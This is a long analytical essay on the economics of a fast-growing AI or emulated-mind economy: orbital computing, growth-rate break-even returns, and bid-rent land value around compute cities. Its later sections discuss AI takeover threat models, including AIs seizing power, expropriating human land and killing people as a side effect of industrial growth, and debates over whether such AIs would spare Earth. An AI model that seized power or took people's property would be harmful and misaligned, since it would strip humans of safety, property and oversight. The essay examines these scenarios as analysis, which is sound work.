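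A nuclear-powered data centre on the ground releases about three kilowatts of heat for each kilowatt of computing, including the losses at the power station. Moving it to low orbit would cut the heat that reaches Earth to about a third, so computing could double less than twice before that heat returned to its original level. A solar-powered data centre on the ground may warm the planet less than one in low orbit, although it needs land.

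Space in the best orbits would run out first. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the dawn-dusk band in low orbit has room for terawatts of computing. That is many times what the world's data centres use today, but far below 1,900 terawatts.

Higher orbits have more room and send less heat to Earth. From geostationary orbit, Earth fills about half a percent of the sky, so each kilowatt of computing would add only about 25 watts of heat to Earth. Launch costs more and replies from the ground take longer, but a cluster whose members deal mainly with each other would lose little by moving there. It would still be close enough to receive new chips from factories on Earth every few years. To grow much further, it would need panels, radiators and eventually chips made from materials found beyond Earth.

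## Growth models: whether distant projects pay in a fast-growing economy

Making panels and chips beyond Earth ties up capital for months or years before it produces anything. The cost of that wait depends on what the capital would have earned at home. Suppose capital at home doubles every D months, and a distant project ties it up for T months longer than a home investment would. By the time the distant project pays off, the same outlay at home would have grown to

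2^(T/D)

times its original size, so the project has to return at least that multiple to break even. A trip to Mars takes about eight months with present rockets. If capital at home doubles every month, a cargo has to be worth 2^8, or 256, times its cost when it arrives. The Moon is three days away, about a tenth of a month, so a cargo sent there has to be worth only 7% more than it cost.

The table gives the return that a project needs, as a multiple of the outlay.

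| Capital at home doubles every | Three days to the Moon | Eight months to Mars | Lunar factory that takes a year longer to build than one on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.35 | 30 billion | 5 quadrillion |
| 1 month | 1.07 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 6 months | 1.01 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1 year | 1.006 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 7.5 years | 1.001 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| 15 years | 1.0004 | 1.03 | 1.05 |

Based on travel time alone, fast growth is a strong reason to avoid Mars but a weak reason to avoid orbit or the Moon. The Moon keeps that advantage only if work there goes almost as quickly as work on Earth. If the economy doubles every month, a year's delay in building a lunar factory means missing far more growth than a voyage to Mars does.

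Mars is also at a disadvantage because it lines up with Earth for an efficient trip only once every 26 months. Cargo that became ready at a random time would wait 13 months on average. If the economy doubled every month, that wait would multiply the required return by another 8,192. A more powerful rocket could leave sooner but would cost more.

D should be the doubling time of invested capital, which is usually shorter than that of the whole economy because people consume part of what they produce. For example, the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, while an investment that earns 7% a year doubles in about ten.

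Fast growth also lowers the value of anything that earns its return slowly. If capital doubles every year, five years of steady output from a satellite is worth as much as 1.4 years of output received today. If it doubles every month, the same five years of output is worth about six weeks of output received today. Equipment on the ground loses value in the same way, so investors would favour whatever is cheapest to build, even if it soon wears out. Hanson expects capital to become less durable in the em economy for this reason. A satellite is at a disadvantage because its owner must pay for the launch before it earns anything.

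### Impatience and interest

The break-even rule does not include the speed-up, s. An eight-month voyage would feel like 667 years to a kilo-em, but that alone does not rule out a kilo-em paying for one.

The economist Paul Krugman solved a similar puzzle in *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, a half-joking paper he wrote in 1978 (Krugman 2010). When a merchant's ship travels at close to the speed of light, less time passes for the crew than for people at home because of relativity, so it isn't obvious which clock the merchant should use to calculate interest on the cargo. Krugman's answer is the clocks at home, because the merchant could have bought a bond there instead, and the bond's value when the ship returns does not depend on how much the crew has aged. If each leg of the trip takes N years by those clocks and the yearly interest rate is r, the venture must return at least (1 + r)^(2N)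 times its cost.

Krugman's reasoning also applies to fast minds, although they experience more time than the calendar shows and his crew experiences less. A bond that doubles every month is worth 256 times as much after eight months, no matter how fast its owner thinks.

Fast minds could still be impatient. If a kilo-em cared 1% less about each subjective year than the one before, it would value a payment eight months away at about 0.1% of the same payment now. But it would also refuse to invest at home, even if its money doubled every month, because a month would feel like 83 years and it would value the doubled sum at only 87% of the original. More patient investors, including humans and slower ems, would keep reinvesting and would soon own nearly all the capital. The return on new factories would then set the interest rate, and Hanson says the speed of ems should not raise growth much.

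Running minds faster could also raise the required return, because wars and revolutions would happen more often per calendar year if their rate in subjective time stayed the same. An institution with a 0.1% chance of collapsing in each subjective year would have a 49% chance of collapsing during an eight-month voyage if its members were kilo-ems. An investor who expected to lose everything in a collapse would need about twice the usual return. That is a serious risk, but it raises the required return much less than monthly doubling, which multiplies it by 256.

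### Hanson's grounds for doubling in weeks

Hanson bases his estimate on how fast factories could reproduce their own mass and on how growth has sped up through economic history. He illustrates the first with the self-copying 3D printers that Caplan found unconvincing. For the second, according to his blog post *The Great Cycle Rule*, the human population doubled roughly every quarter of a million years when people foraged and every thousand years when they farmed, and the industrial economy has doubled every 15 years. Growth under farming was therefore about 250 times as fast as under foraging, and growth under industry about 67 times as fast as under farming.

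If the next era sped up by a factor in that range, the economy would double every three to twelve weeks. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson gets one week to one month from this method and uses one month for the rest of the book, though his own rounded figures suggest somewhat slower growth. Two past transitions are also very little evidence for a third.

Hanson estimates the length of the em era from the same history. By his dates, foragers doubled about eight times in two million years, farmers doubled about ten times in ten thousand years, and the industrial economy has doubled about 13 times in two hundred years. If the em economy doubled monthly, a similar number of doublings would take about a year, and Hanson allows a year or two. In another post, *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he argues that ten doublings would still bring a whole age of change for ems, because a typical em would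 experience at least ten subjective centuries in that time.

An eight-month voyage would take up between a third and two-thirds of such an era, and it is unclear what would follow the era. If the historical pattern continued, growth would speed up again and distant projects would become even less attractive. They would become much more attractive if growth slowed because the economy had reached physical limits.

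### Recent estimates for AI-driven industry

The best evidence about growth without human workers now comes from records of what industries buy from one another. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government tables of these purchases, covering 402 industries, to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work. With 2017 production methods, physical output could double about once a year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it.

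Growth is slower today because factories need workers, who can't be manufactured. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would remove the limit on labor. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, from Binder's series of posts on the forum LessWrong, applies the break-even logic to construction projects on Earth. If the economy doubles every ten months, money committed at the start of a two-year project could have grown more than fivefold elsewhere by the end. But builders spend gradually, so the average dollar is tied up for only about half the construction time. A spacecraft's cost also builds up gradually, but after launch all of its capital is tied up for the whole voyage.

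*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates that the economy could double every four to eight months if robots changed how factories work, using only existing methods or ones that industry used in the past. Factories would need no offices, for example, and could build cheaper machines that wore out sooner. Older methods that used more workers but less machinery than modern ones, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, would also become attractive again.

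This growth would not begin at full speed, because the present economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models how installed capacity in each sector limits the shift in production. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years and the next about two.

The research group Forethought has arrived at similar or faster growth rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a $100,000 humanoid robot would earn 200% of its price each year. If its owners immediately spent all the earnings on more robots at the same price, the number of robots would double about every four months. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for doubling every week. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs factories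 that copy themselves, and finally builds things atom by atom.

Some living things already copy themselves faster than that. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in less than 48 hours, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. But duckweed doesn't have to make computer chips or build a power grid, so its growth is better evidence that physics allows fast copying than that industry will achieve it.

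### What the skeptics expect

Hanson replied to Caplan's objection about bottlenecks that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. Caplan answered in Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling would require overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", since bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. Even if ems arrived, he put the chance of monthly doubling at one in a million at most. He predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree.

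Jones and Tonetti give a more formal reason for slow growth. In their model, tasks are complements, so the ones that machines do poorly limit total output. For example, a company with unlimited free steel but a fixed number of electricians can complete only a limited number of buildings.

Binder replies that workers freed from automated tasks could take over the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This helps, but 20-fold growth is only a little over four doublings. If production doubled every month, the shortage would come in about four months, before a ship could reach Mars. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks before that, which is more plausible if production doubles once a year and they have about four years.

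Caplan made his objection before these calculations existed. They resolve part of it, because Binder allows for scarcer ores and construction delays, but they can't resolve the part about politics. Doubling in about a year therefore has reasonable support if full automation arrives and governments allow the factories, while doubling in a month still depends on untested technology or Hanson's historical pattern. The difference matters a great deal for Mars, because with yearly doubling a cargo has to return 1.6 times its cost, which a good mine or factory might well do.

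### Returns from other stars

The researcher Carl Shulman has calculated whether a mission to another star could return more than investing at home. He imagines a small probe carrying self-copying robots that would build solar collectors and computers at the destination and send back research results, designs and entertainment. The mission would need about a millionth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches Earth's surface in a year. Collectors around a whole star could gather about two billion times as much energy as that sunlight each year, and could keep running for billions of years.

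At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe would take 42 years to reach the nearest star, and its first message would take another four to come back. Money that earns 7% a year would grow about 24-fold in that time, far less than a million-fold. At a hundredth of the speed of light, the wait would be almost 430 years, and the money would grow about four trillion-fold. Collectors that captured about 0.2% of the star's light would gather enough energy in a year to match that growth, so the mission could still pay if the robots built them soon after arriving, or if interest rates were lower.

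These are ratios of energy, and people on Earth can't spend energy that is four light-years away. Investors would profit only if the colony sent back something valuable and still recognized their claim to it. Shulman notes that a colony that favoured neither of its founders would be a new trading partner for everyone. Few private investors would pay for that, though a government might. Investors who face a yearly wealth tax of 2% also have to discount the future by at least that much.

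Faster growth at home raises the required return. With yearly doubling, the 47-year mission would have to return about 140 trillion times its cost. With monthly doubling, the required multiple would have 169 zeros. But no economy could grow that much, because energy use can double only 44 times from humanity's current 20 terawatts before it equals the Sun's entire output.

It is more realistic to assume that the boom ends. If the economy doubles every month for 18 months and then goes back to doubling every 15 years, a probe launched on the first day would have to return about two million times its cost. An investor who kept the money at home until the boom ended would have 262,000 times as much to spend, and a probe launched then would need to return only about nine times its cost. The investor therefore has a reason to delay the launch by a year and a half, which is very little compared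 with a 47-year wait.

Hanson reached much the same conclusion in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), which describes a wave of colonists spreading between the stars over the next million years. He expects the wave to begin after growth near Earth slows, and each colony to send out new ships only once its own capital is growing more slowly. His claim that ems would stay home is therefore about an early period of fast growth and is compatible with their successors leaving.

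That chapter also describes a reason for colonists not to leave too early. While the economy near Earth is growing or innovating quickly, those who stay can later send richer and better-equipped expeditions to overrun anyone who left without permission. Once growth slows and technology stops improving, those who stayed can no longer catch up. A single group determined to expand could still leave during the boom, but it might later lose whatever it had claimed.

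### Solar collectors around the Sun

Fast growth makes long waits harder to justify, but it also makes enormous projects feasible. In a discussion of Caplan's criticisms on Hanson's blog, a reader calculated how soon an economy that doubled every month could surround the Sun with solar collectors. He got about two years, starting from the world's cement production of about two billion tonnes a year and assuming solar cells a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) thick. He agreed that a trip to Mars by present rockets would seem extremely long to a fast em, but thought ems would develop faster transport, such as fusion rockets or laser-pushed sails. He concluded that early ems would cover most of the Earth and enclose the Sun.

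Someone in the same discussion gave a possible answer, though apparently to a question about breeding people to serve as better models for ems. They wrote that there would not be enough time, because the whole em era would last only a year or two. But that is nearly as long as the reader's project would take, so the answer is weaker than it first seems.

The reader's estimate is a little optimistic. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a micron-thick shell of silicon would weigh about 660,000 trillion tonnes, and building it would take 32 months of monthly doublings. A shell closer to the Sun would be smaller and take less time.

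The source of the material matters more. Lifting that much mass out of Earth's gravity would take about 700,000 years, even with perfect efficiency and 1,900 terawatts of power, Earth's heat limit. The factories would have to be somewhere else, perhaps on Mercury, where the shell would use about 0.2% of the planet. Someone would first have to send a small factory there. If it weighed 1,000 tonnes, it would need 49 doublings, which would take about four years after landing if it doubled every month, or about half a century if it doubled every year.

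But capturing even a small fraction of the Sun's output would bring benefits. Collectors weighing about three million tonnes would intercept 1,900 terawatts of sunlight. The 1,000-tonne factory could make them after about 12 doublings. If ems launched it at the start of their era and it arrived eight months later, it would reach that point 20 months into the era, within the two years that Hanson allows.

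This calculation favours the factory because it leaves out the frames and wiring that micron-thin cells need, and the equipment to use their power. It also assumes that a 1,000-tonne factory on an empty planet could copy itself as quickly as Earth's whole industrial economy. If so, monthly doubling would draw industry into space almost as soon as it made Mars seem a bad investment. Otherwise, most of the growth would stay on Earth.

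### Why the first cluster would be on Earth

Earth already has factories, power stations, suppliers and customers, as well as cool water for removing heat. A lunar steel industry that started at 1,000 tonnes a year would have to double its output 21 times to match world production of almost two billion tonnes, even if production on Earth stopped growing. Steel is also one of the simpler products. Binder's tables list hundreds of industries that depend on one another, and nearly all of them would start from nothing on the Moon.

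Earth also has plenty of room for new industry outside its present centres. Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2008), thinks people will colonize Antarctica and the oceans long before space, because those places are much less harsh and have plenty of sunlight and materials. Harsh conditions would matter less for robots than for people, but robots would still benefit from nearby repair shops and ports.

### What could start a second cluster

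A cluster elsewhere would first have to make most of what it needs. In the simplest model from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, capital produces more capital at a steady rate, but each new machine starts work only after a delay. An industry that would double every month with no delay would double only every four months if all its new machines spent eight months in transit.

Even small imports are a problem at that speed. Suppose a colony on Mars doubled every month and imported 1% of its mass from Earth. During an eight-month trip, the colony would grow to 256 times its size, so the ships on their way would have to carry about two and a half times its current mass. For a colony on the Moon, the cargo in transit would be less than a thousandth of the colony's mass. A lunar cluster could therefore grow for a long time on imported chips, while one on Mars would have to make its own almost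 from the start.

Chips are probably the hardest part to make locally. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* argued that chip production would hold back growth even on Earth, because the industry is complex and takes years to expand. Binder answered that chips are only a small share of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, but added that he had not studied the problem in detail. Even if that share is small, chips can still matter on another planet if nobody there can make them.

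Cheaper energy would be another reason to build elsewhere. Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, but it matters more to an industry that is copying itself, because the power supply has to grow as fast as everything else. Binder estimates that, at present costs, an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

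A present-day solar panel needs about a year to produce as much energy as went into making it. An industry powered only by such panels therefore can't double in less than about eight months, even if all its energy goes into making more panels and nothing else slows it down. In an orbit with eight times as much sunlight, the limit would fall to about one month. Factories in space would have a large advantage as long as energy limited growth. Energy might not be the limit for long, since engineers on Earth could also make much lighter panels designed to last a year or so.

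Saturation at home would have the strongest effect. If industry on Earth doubled every 12 months, a lunar cluster that started at a thousandth of its size and doubled every 10 months would take about 50 years to catch up. If heat, land or regulation stopped Earth's industry from growing from the start, the same cluster would catch up in a little over eight years.

Investors would move sooner than that, because they compare the returns on new projects, not the sizes of the two economies. Once a new factory earns more on the Moon than on Earth, new capital goes to the Moon, even though nearly all existing industry is still on Earth. With monthly doubling, the heat limit alone could cause this within the em era. With yearly doubling from today's data centres, it would take about 15 years, unless shortages of land or power came first.

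## Scenarios: what a clustered economy would want from human-held land

Hanson told MIT IDE that humans would keep the land outside the em cities, "at least for a while". That would be nearly all of the planet's land. A city 30 kilometres across covers about 700 square kilometres, less than half the area of Greater London, and ten such cities would take up 0.005% of the world's land. In the book's *Introduction*, humans live far from these cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments in the em economy.

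Those figures cover only the land under the computers. Clustering keeps that area small, but it also keeps the computers on Earth, where they need power, metal and cooling water. An economy that depended less on proximity might use more land for buildings and still need less of Earth's land and resources overall, because more of its activity could move off Earth.

### Why humans might keep their property

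Hanson's reasons for optimism are legal and social. He compares humans in the em era to today's retirees, who earn no wages but whom "we rarely kill or steal from". Humans' share of the world's wealth would fall while its total value rose quickly. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he calls this "a reasonable hope" if ems rely on the same legal, financial and political systems as humans, or closely connected ones, and keep many direct social ties to humans.

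Hanson's blog post *Prefer law to values* explains why the shared systems matter. Someone choosing a country to retire to cares less about the inhabitants' values than about whether they respect property. Robots would need law to keep the peace among themselves. Hanson argues that if the same law protected humans, they could live well among robots far more capable than themselves, whatever the robots wanted.

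Caplan replied that a year is a long time for fast minds. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he put the chance at around 40% per human year. That figure assumes about 100 generations a year, which for kilo-ems means ten subjective years per generation. With 25-year generations, the chance would be 18% in one year and 33% in two. The 0.5% is only an illustration, but Caplan is right that a small risk per generation adds up quickly. Hanson answered that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two of the em era, and that "'A reasonable hope' is quite different from 'don't worry.'"

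Even perfect respect for property rights would not keep human land as it is, because owners could still sell. Buyers building a computer cluster could offer far more for some land than any farmer could.

### Which land would gain value

Economists analyse such offers with the *bid-rent* model, which Johann Heinrich von Thünen devised in 1826 to explain the pattern of farming around German towns. In the version that Fujita and Thisse (2012), in *The von Thünen Model and Land Rent Formation*, set out, a town stands in the middle of a featureless plain and buys everything the plain produces. Suppose a product sells in town for p, after all costs except land and transport. It costs t per kilometre to ship, and making one unit takes an area a of land. At distance r from town, the most its producer can pay for each unit of land is

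(p − t·r) / a

The highest bidder gets each site. Bids fall by t/a per kilometre from the town, so users with high transport costs relative to the land they occupy get the nearest sites. Other users form rings around them, and beyond the last ring is wilderness that nobody will pay for.

The same rule applies to housing. Duranton and Puga (2014), in *Urban land use*, show that house prices fall with each kilometre from the centre by the extra cost of commuting divided by the amount of housing a resident uses. For fast minds, communication delay replaces commuting. They lose a lot with each kilometre, and many fit on a hectare, so they would outbid everyone for the centre. Solar farms need a lot of land and can send power by wire, so they would form a wide ring outside.

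To estimate how far that ring would reach, suppose a city uses 10 terawatts, half of humanity's current total energy use, and gets it from solar farms that average 10 watts per square metre. The farms would cover a million square kilometres, a disc with a radius of about 565 kilometres. Suppose also that transmission costs $10 per megawatt-hour for every 1,000 kilometres and that farmland rents for $400 per hectare per year.

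The outermost solar farm has to match the $400 per hectare that a farmer would pay. A hectare just outside the city produces the same 876 megawatt-hours a year, but the electricity travels 550 kilometres less, which saves about $4,800. Its rent is therefore about $5,200, or 13 times what a farmer would pay. If the city's demand quadrupled, the ring would extend to 1,130 kilometres, and rent beside the city would rise to about $10,000.

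Real land varies in quality as well as location. David Ricardo explained rent by differences in quality, and an AI economy would pay for both. Land with existing power lines would gain value early, since data centre companies already choose sites where they can get power soon. Ports would too, because the machinery for the farms has to be shipped in, and so would coasts and large rivers, because of cooling. Mineral deposits are valuable wherever they are, so a village above a large copper deposit might receive an offer decades before its neighbours did.

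Cold water and strong sunlight are rarely found in the same place. A city on an Arctic coast would be easy to cool, and the city itself would displace hardly anyone because so few people live there. But its solar farms would have to be either much larger than in the example or thousands of kilometres to the south, where many more people live.

Demand would come last to remote land with ordinary soil and no useful minerals. It could still arrive soon if energy use doubled every year, because the radius of the ring would then grow by 41% a year, from 565 to 3,200 kilometres in five years.

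Whether rising rents help people depends on who owns the land. Fujita and Thisse describe a region whose exports become so profitable that nobody there can afford to grow food for local use. If the inhabitants own the land, they can import food and still be better off, but if absentee landlords collect the rent, the inhabitants are worse off. Rising rents near the em city would likewise enrich farmers who own their land and force tenant farmers to leave.

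### How much land ten terawatts would take

Solar farms need more land than the other main ways to power the city. The table compares them, assuming that a one-gigawatt reactor takes up three square kilometres, including its grounds, and that ground stations receiving power beamed from orbit as microwaves collect an average of 50 watts per square metre. The higher figure for solar farms, 40 watts, assumes efficient, closely packed panels in a sunny place.

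| Use of land | Area (square kilometres) | Share of Earth's land |
|---|---|---|
| The city itself | 700 | 0.0005% |
| Nuclear power stations | 30,000 | 0.02% |
| Receivers for power from orbit | 200,000 | 0.13% |
| Solar farms at 40 W per square metre | 250,000 | 0.17% |
| Solar farms at 10 W per square metre | 1,000,000 | 0.7% |

The largest of these areas is about the size of Egypt and more than 1,400 times the size of the city. If the same computers stood in scattered data centres, at four square kilometres per gigawatt, the buildings would cover 40,000 square kilometres. Packing them into one city would save about 39,000 square kilometres. But if the need to be close together also kept the computers out of orbit, the solar farms would stay on the ground, where they take up 25 times as much land as the packing saves.

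The solar farms would cover less than 1% of the world's land, and much of that could be desert, but seven more doublings of demand would cover all the land on Earth. Nuclear power would reach Earth's heat limit before it ran out of land. Ten terawatts of nuclear electricity releases about 30 terawatts of heat, and six doublings would bring that to the limit of about 1,900 terawatts. At that point the reactors would occupy just 1.3% of the land. Fuel is also a constraint, since 10,000 reactors of present designs would use about two million tonnes of mined uranium a year and exhaust known deposits in about four years. Breeder reactors, which get far more energy from each tonne, would make the supply last much longer.

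Mining would extend the demand for land well beyond the solar farms. Because the sun doesn't always shine, generating an average of 10 terawatts takes about 50 terawatts of panels. At today's weight per watt, those panels would total 2.5 billion tonnes, more than the world's annual steel production. At four tonnes of copper per megawatt, the farms would need 200 million tonnes, or almost nine years of mining at the present rate. Aluminium could replace some of the copper, but it would have to be mined too. The mines would cover much less land than the panels, but they would have to be where the ore is, even if people live there.

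Cooling the city would affect neighbours who had sold no land. Even with Hanson's ice slurry, carrying away 10 terawatts takes about 17,000 cubic metres of water a second, roughly the flow of the Mississippi. Ordinary water that warmed by 10 °C would need 14 times that flow, more than the Amazon's, so the city would almost certainly have to use the sea. Hanson's *Introduction* also describes hot winds rising from the city into tall clouds. Averaged over the planet, the heat would be negligible. If it all stayed within the surrounding million square kilometres, it would add 10 watts per square metre there, nearly three times the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Winds would spread it over a larger area, but people near the city would still notice it long before the global climate changed.

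### Whether powerful AIs would spare Earth

Bid rents matter only while owners can refuse to sell. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, considers AIs that have seized effectively all power and no longer need owners' consent. If they did not care about people and had no outside reason to protect them, he expects everyone would die, probably as a side effect of industrial growth. But keeping people alive would probably slow that growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Greenblatt thinks a patient AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even very slight concern for people might be enough to save them. He gives about a 70% chance that such concern exists and is enough.

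An AI would have to sacrifice less to save people than to save their land. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only slight concern for people might boil the oceans and keep humans in a shelter. To leave Earth in good condition, it would have to do more of its growing in space. In the discussion after the post, he estimated that this would cause a delay of less than three years, and probably less than one, which he still considered a loss of about a billionth of the total.

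The figure of one billionth is easy to check. Because the universe is expanding, a ship that left today at nearly the speed of light could reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light-years. Each year of waiting shrinks that radius by about one light-year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so a three-year delay loses about 3 × 3/16.5 billion of the reachable volume, or a little over half a billionth.

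The three years are less certain, because they depend on how fast industry can grow from a small start. The small lunar steel industry in the earlier example needs 21 doublings to match Earth's present output. That takes 21 months with monthly doubling, which is within Greenblatt's estimate, but 21 years with yearly doubling. An industry that started a thousand times larger, at a million tonnes a year, would need only 11 doublings, but they would have to average about three months each to finish within three years. At growth rates that have reasonable support, sparing Earth would probably take a decade or two. That would hardly matter to a patient AI, since even a 21-year delay would lose less than four billionths of what it could reach.

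Others in the same debate answered that Earth is hardest to give up in the first years. An AI starts with Earth's materials within reach and has to send a small factory somewhere else before it can use any others. One commenter compared this to human mining companies, which dig in Australia although the asteroids hold far more metal. One reply was that an AI could expand into space and keep mining Earth at the same time. That is a good objection to the idea that AIs would simply leave, but it offers human landholders no reassurance.

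How much an AI loses from an early delay depends on whether it has rivals. If an AI that controlled everything waited three years, it would lose three years out of billions. If an AI with rivals waited that long while they doubled every year, it would end up an eighth of their size. If they doubled every month, it would be about 70 billion times smaller. Greenblatt makes exceptions for AIs in an industrial race that can't coordinate, and for impatient AIs that would lose much more than a millionth of what they value if they waited a month. A fast-growing competitive economy like the one Hanson describes is close to the first exception, unless its laws bind all the competitors equally.

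Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he rejects the claim that AIs will leave humans alone because the solar system is so large. Earth covers about 0.45 billionths of the sky as seen from the Sun, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would have to give up that share of its energy to leave Earth in daylight. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could easily afford but would pay only if he wanted to.

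That fraction is almost the same as the half-billionth for a three-year delay, so Yudkowsky and Greenblatt disagree mainly about whether an AI would be willing to give it up. In the *Transcript* of a question session for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agreed that very slight concern for humans would be enough. But he thinks building an AI that cares slightly is as hard as building one that cares fully, much as a computer that ran Windows 11 only occasionally would still need all of Windows 11. He also said an AI could start colonizing the universe slightly earlier if it first used up the energy readily available on Earth's surface.

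Greenblatt's case also depends on how an AI weighs a small share of something enormous. A reader pointed out that if an AI gave up one of a billion reachable galaxies to spare Earth, it would still lose an entire galaxy. The reader added that a shopper who slightly likes apples but prefers peaches may never buy an apple. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that cares enough to give up a tiny share of its resources, however large that share is in absolute terms. Humans sometimes behave this way, and he thinks most people would not kill a planet of aliens to gain one more galaxy. His critics see little reason to expect the same of an AI.

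John Clark Levin doubts another part of the scenario, that humans would die passively as industry grew around them. He thinks they would fight back, and he expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. If he is right, the first large seizure of land could decide the outcome, long before industry had covered much of the planet.

Signal delay plays almost no part in this dispute. How long it would take to start again on the Moon, and how much an AI would lose by falling behind a rival, depend on engineering and growth rates. How much an AI would give up for people it doesn't need depends on its values. The closest link to thinking speed is Yudkowsky's remark in the podcast session that minds running 10,000 times as fast as people would find human helpers "glacially slow" and would want fast machinery of their own. That machinery would need sites and materials, which would be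 most convenient to get on Earth.

### When taking land would pay

Law could protect humans from AIs that did not care about them if stealing cost the AIs more than they gained. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post responding to Hanson, begins by saying that a powerful AI would seem to gain from taking someone's property if the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded anything the owner might produce with it. In the earlier example, a hectare beside the em city is worth $5,200 a year to a solar company and $400 to a farmer. The company would gain by stealing the land unless the theft cost at least as much as the rent it avoided.

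Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that taking the land would harm AIs much more than one farmer's resistance could. People respect property partly because they expect others to, and this agreement does not depend on affection or a balance of force. If AIs took land from humans who no longer did any useful work, they would weaken the rule that protects their own possessions. On this view, an AI that owned a lot would have a selfish reason to leave human owners alone.

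That reason requires AIs to own things, which the law does not now allow. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that present law would probably trap humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling the other even though conflict is costly for both. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can, so that peaceful trade would be worth more to both sides.

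Yudkowsky points out that trading with Native Americans was not always more profitable for Europeans than taking their land, because the people's labour wasn't necessarily worth more than the land they lived on. Europeans had strong property law among themselves but often did not apply it to Native Americans. Guive's argument works only if AIs see human ownership as part of the same system as their own, which is the condition Hanson attached to his hope. That condition is most plausible at first, while AIs and humans still share courts, banks and companies. Each year of growth makes it easier for AIs to build institutions that leave humans out.

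### Where growth happens

Demand for human-held land also depends on how much of the economy moves into space. Suppose computing uses 10 terawatts, the industry that builds and supplies it uses another 10, and solar farms producing 10 watts per square metre supply all the power used on the ground.

| Arrangement | Solar land needed | Human-held land most in demand |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the ground | 2 million km² (1.3%) | Around cities, power lines, ports and cooling water; minerals anywhere |
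| Computing in orbit, industry on the ground | About 1.1 million km² (0.7%) | Factory sites, launch coasts and minerals |
| Industry and computing in space | Little, once the move is complete | Factory and launch sites during the move |

If everything is on the ground, the bid-rent map applies in full. Strong clustering also favours this arrangement, because a dense city is easier to build beside an ocean than in orbit. The more the economy resembled Hanson's, the more land its power supply would need.

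Moving the computers to orbit would remove most of their own demand for land, even counting the land needed to fuel the rockets. If they had the same mass per kilowatt as today's Starlink satellites, 10 terawatts of computing would weigh about 205 million tonnes. Replacing it every five years would take around 550 Starship flights a day. Each flight burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, and making the fuel with solar power at 50% efficiency would need about 67,000 square kilometres of panels, compared with a million square kilometres to run the same computers on the ground.

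Half the economy would still be on Earth, though, and demand for some kinds of land would rise. The satellites need metal and factories, and hundreds of launches a day need long stretches of coast with few people nearby. At present launch prices, companies would fill much of the land before orbit became the cheaper place to build, unless governments or local owners refused to let them build.

Industry in space would move Earth from the center of the economy to its edge. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, compared with 2.8 from the Moon, so a space economy would get its metal from almost anywhere else first. Earth would then be the wilderness beyond the last ring in von Thünen's model. Demand for human-held land would peak before then, while industry on Earth was building the first large factories to send to space. That period could last from under two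 years to about two decades, depending on how fast industry doubled.

Even if distance protected Earth's land, it would not protect its sunlight. Collectors close to the Sun could block the light that reaches Earth. If they formed a complete shell, their owners would have to leave a gap for Earth's light or send power to replace it. Humans could hold legal title to all of Earth's land and still depend on those owners for daylight.
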